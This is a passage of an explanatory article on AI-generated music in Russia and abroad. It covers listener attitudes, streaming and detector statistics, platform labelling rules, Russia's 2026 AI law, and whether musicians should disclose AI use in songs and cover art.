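Attitudes seem to be getting worse as people hear more AI music. Half of the Germans believed they had heard a wholly AI-made song, up from 36% a year earlier, but the share who expected such music to become popular fell from 46% to 33%. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that the entertainment research company Luminate found a similar trend. Net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, with a notable decline among young listeners. A negative figure presumably means more people were put off than interested.

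### What people actually play

AI songs have nevertheless become hits in Russia. TopHit, a company that counts online plays of songs, ranked an AI-made track eighth for the first half of 2026, behind seven songs by human artists. The track was "Сыпь, гармоника!" by a project called SDP, which used AI to set a poem by Sergei Yesenin to music and sing it. TopHit's founder, Igor Kraev, said in Российская газета's *Zivert, Icegergert и сгенерированные ИИ "артисты"* (2026) that 69 of the 500 most popular tracks, or about 14%, were AI-generated. Virtual artists made up 28 of the top 500 performers.

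Some of these performers have a following. A singing Snegurochka, the Snow Maiden of Russian New Year celebrations, has fan clubs. The programmer and blogger Sasha Komovich helped create her with AI. The fans presumably know that Snegurochka isn't a real person, so a label would give them little reason to stop listening.

Wholly AI-made tracks draw 1–3% of streams on Deezer, which suggests far less interest. In October 2026 Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. It had also judged that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, for example because bots played the tracks to collect royalties. If that rate still applied, real listeners' plays of AI-made tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams on Deezer.

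Both results can be true. Kraev counted songs in a list of hits, while Deezer counted all plays, and most uploads of any kind never find an audience. A few dozen AI songs can be very popular while millions of others go unheard. Deezer also keeps wholly AI-made tracks out of its recommendations, which must reduce their share. Kraev's count may also include songs that people wrote and then partly generated, which Deezer's figure leaves out. Taste may also differ between Russia and the countries where most Deezer users live.

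Listeners' own accounts are less reliable than either count. In the KION poll, 23% said they listened to AI tracks and 77% said they had none in their playlists. But most respondents admitted that they couldn't always recognise AI music, so some of the 77% probably had AI songs without knowing it. People's intentions are also uncertain. In the Deezer and Ipsos poll, 43% of streaming users said they would skip wholly AI-made songs and 41% said they would filter them out, yet 61% said they would listen at least once out of curiosity.

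### How much new music is made with AI, and who admits it

SubmitHub, a platform musicians use to send songs to playlist editors and blogs, tried to measure AI use from recordings. It ran its detector, SH Labs, on more than a million songs released in July 2026. MusicRadar's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* reports that the detector classed 23.2% as wholly AI-generated and another 15.3% as containing AI audio that people had modified or processed, for a total of 38.5%.

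Headlines sometimes overstated this. *Study shows 40% of music released in July was AI generated* (Nguyen, 2026) is accurate only for the 23.2%, since the other songs it counts were partly human work. The study also doesn't cover promotional use, because a detector of this kind analyses audio and would count a human recording with AI-generated cover art as human.

In the best-known result about honesty, submitters had tagged 31% of the AI-generated songs as not AI-generated, according to Kielty. MMR Magazine's *Analysis shows significant portion of recent music releases involved automated tools* instead describes the 31% as the share of artists with flagged music who claimed they hadn't used AI. This wording leaves open the possibility that the detector was wrong, whereas Kielty's makes the submitters look dishonest. The 31% may also apply only to songs sent to SubmitHub, because a song released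 elsewhere would have no such tag.

Detector errors alone probably don't explain the disagreement. Suppose the 31% applied to every flagged song, all those submitters were right, and the detector missed no AI songs. Wrongly flagged songs would then be 31% of 38.5%, or about 12% of all releases. Human-made songs would make up about 73% of releases, so the detector would have wrongly flagged roughly one in six of them. That would be a very poor result for a tool that the music shops Bandcamp and Traxsource use.

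Even if the detector wrongly flagged only 5% of human-made songs, about 8% of all flagged songs would be false alarms. In a sample of a million songs, that would be over 30,000 releases by people who had no AI use to disclose. SubmitHub also has an interest in the result, since it makes the detector and launched it to deal with what it called a "growing disclosure problem".

Yandex Music estimates that about 27% of new releases and 4.4% of its catalogue were made wholly or partly with AI, according to Sostav.ru. The 27% figure is lower than SubmitHub's 38.5%, which could be because the detectors, catalogues or definitions of partial use differed. Both estimates imply that AI is now common in new recordings, even though Zvuk's respondents used it mostly for promotion. One person with a song generator can release hundreds of tracks, so AI's share of new releases may be much higher than the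 share of musicians who generate songs.

### The labelling rules

Yandex Music began labelling tracks on 8 September 2026. A track's description can show that its makers used AI for all or part of it. The service's updated rules require rights holders to supply this information, whereas BFM.ru had described a voluntary system in August. If they supply nothing and Yandex considers AI use very likely, listeners see a warning that the track was possibly made with AI. Yandex bases this assessment on its own detector and user reports.

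Listeners can also choose a "Less AI" setting, which reduces mainly AI-made music in their recommendations. The new rules ban imitations of famous singers' voices and mass uploads of near-identical tracks, whether or not the uploader used AI.

Since September 2026, Spotify has labeled artists' profiles, rather than individual songs, when people release AI content under those artists' names. Russian experts supported the idea and hoped that domestic services would follow, according to BFM.ru's *Spotify начнет маркировать профили ИИ-артистов осенью* (2026). The rule matters to Russian musicians mainly if they release music abroad.

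Zvuk has no publicly known labelling policy for music in its catalogue. Under Singl's terms, songs made with it shouldn't appear in the catalogue as commercial releases.

Deezer labels wholly AI-made tracks, while Beatport, a download shop used mainly by DJs, has banned AI-generated tracks, according to Mixmag Asia's *AI detected in 40% of music released in July, study reveals* (2026). In July 2026, several international industry organisations announced plans for a voluntary badge that artists and labels could use to tell listeners how a song was made.

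#### Russia's AI law

Russia's president signed the country's AI bill into law in July 2026 as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. Lawmakers had removed compulsory labelling from the bill by June. SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) explains that users may label what they make with AI but don't have to. From 1 March 2027, owners of large AI models must make it possible to embed a warning in the files their models generate. Large online platforms must let users display a warning when they publish such content.

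A platform must meet four conditions to fall under this rule, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). People must use it to create personal pages and distribute information, in Russian or another language of Russia's peoples. It must also be able to carry advertising aimed at consumers in Russia and have more than 500,000 daily users there. A social network such as VK clearly fits. A streaming service may not, even if its audience is large enough, because musicians usually deliver songs through distributors rather than from personal pages.

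The Duma had also considered requiring labels on AI content online, but in April 2026 its information policy committee recommended rejecting the bill. The committee's deputy chairman, Anton Gorelikin, argued that "we would have to label 90% of the entire internet" and that scammers would ignore the rule (Business Magazine, *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online*, 2026).

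The idea came back within months. In August a working group prepared amendments to the AI law and the Civil Code that could require users to label images, audio and video made with AI, CNews reported. The amendments do not appear to have become law.

### Three songs under these rules

Anya writes and performs her first song without AI but makes its cover art with Kandinsky. She probably doesn't have to disclose this to Yandex Music, because its labels concern AI used to create the track. Under the AI law, labeling the cover art is at most voluntary. SL Legal includes images among the files that models must be able to label, but Pepeliaev Group describes a right to label only audio and video, so it isn't entirely clear that the law's voluntary labels cover pictures. The August amendments would explicitly apply to her cover art.

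Her second song has an AI-assisted arrangement. Like IOWA, she sketches a choir part with her voice and has a program perform it. If the AI choir stays in the recording, Yandex's label for partial use applies. If she hires singers to replace it, she has still used AI at one stage, but no detector could find it in the finished track, so disclosure depends on her. AI mastering and noise removal raise a similar problem. Yandex counts tracks whose makers used AI "at individual stages", which, read literally, could include any assistive tool, and its exact cutoff is not known.

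Anya makes the third song by giving a song generator a one-sentence prompt. This is the easiest case for Yandex Music, which would label the song as fully made with AI. It isn't clear whether one generated song is enough for Spotify to mark her profile. The case would be much clearer for a virtual singer with only generated songs.

| Rule | Human song, AI cover | AI-assisted arrangement | Wholly generated song |
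|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex Music, since September 2026 | Probably no label | Label for partial use | Label for full use |
| Spotify, since September 2026 | No label | Probably no label | Label on the profile if Spotify treats her as an AI artist |
| Zvuk | No known rule | No known rule | No known rule |
| Russian AI law, from March 2027 | Voluntary at most | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Draft amendments, August 2026 | Label on the cover | Probably a label | Label |

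Songs don't always fit these columns. SDP's hit uses words by a poet who died in 1925, and a neural network generated the music and vocals. A listener would probably call it an AI song, but someone filling in Yandex's form could reasonably argue that the use of AI was partial.

### Should musicians disclose promotional use?

No rule now in force clearly requires Anya to disclose her AI cover, so the decision is hers. One reason to disclose it is that some fans care. The KION respondents who wanted labels were asked about AI content generally, and 37% were willing to pay more for work made only by people. Fans who want bands to keep hiring illustrators can reward those that do only if the others are open about using AI. SubmitHub's founder, Jason Grishkoff, similarly argues that people need enough information to decide whether to engage with AI music.

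Trust is another reason to disclose AI use. Nguyen reports that the independent music sector argues that music's appeal lies in an authentic connection between artists and fans. Getting caught hiding the use of AI cover art could damage that connection more than the art itself would. The German broadcaster DW reports that 52% of respondents in an earlier Deezer study were uncomfortable about being unable to tell AI music from human music. Some people may feel the same about pictures.

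But a label can mislead too. If a streaming service put "made with AI" next to Anya's first song because of its cover, many listeners would assume that she had generated the song. Some would skip it, and a filter for AI music might hide it, so she would lose listeners even though the cover doesn't affect how the song sounds.

Listeners would also learn very little from a label that covered every use of AI. Suppose that 25 of 100 new songs are wholly generated and 40 of the other 75 are human recordings with AI-generated cover art. The label would appear on 65 songs, only 25 of which were generated. A listener who relied on it to avoid generated music would also skip 40 human recordings.

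A compulsory disclosure rule would also be hard to enforce, because a distributor can't reliably tell whether a chatbot drafted a press text or a designer used AI to fill in the background of a cover. The rule would therefore burden honest musicians most, which is a version of Gorelikin's objection. And it would be hard to justify for a post announcing a concert, since few fans expect a singer to write every announcement herself.

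These objections apply mainly to a single label for every use of AI. A separate credit, such as "cover made with AI", would inform the people who care without casting doubt on the song. It would also tell listeners how the artist had used AI, which was the information Germans most often wanted in the Deezer and Ipsos poll, chosen by 48%. Musicians already credit photographers and illustrators, so the extra work would be small.

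The case for disclosure is much stronger when a picture or video could deceive people about facts. An AI drawing of a girl at a bus stop doesn't mislead anyone about Anya, but an AI clip of her singing to a packed stadium might persuade a fan to buy a ticket, or a promoter to book her, because of a concert that never happened.
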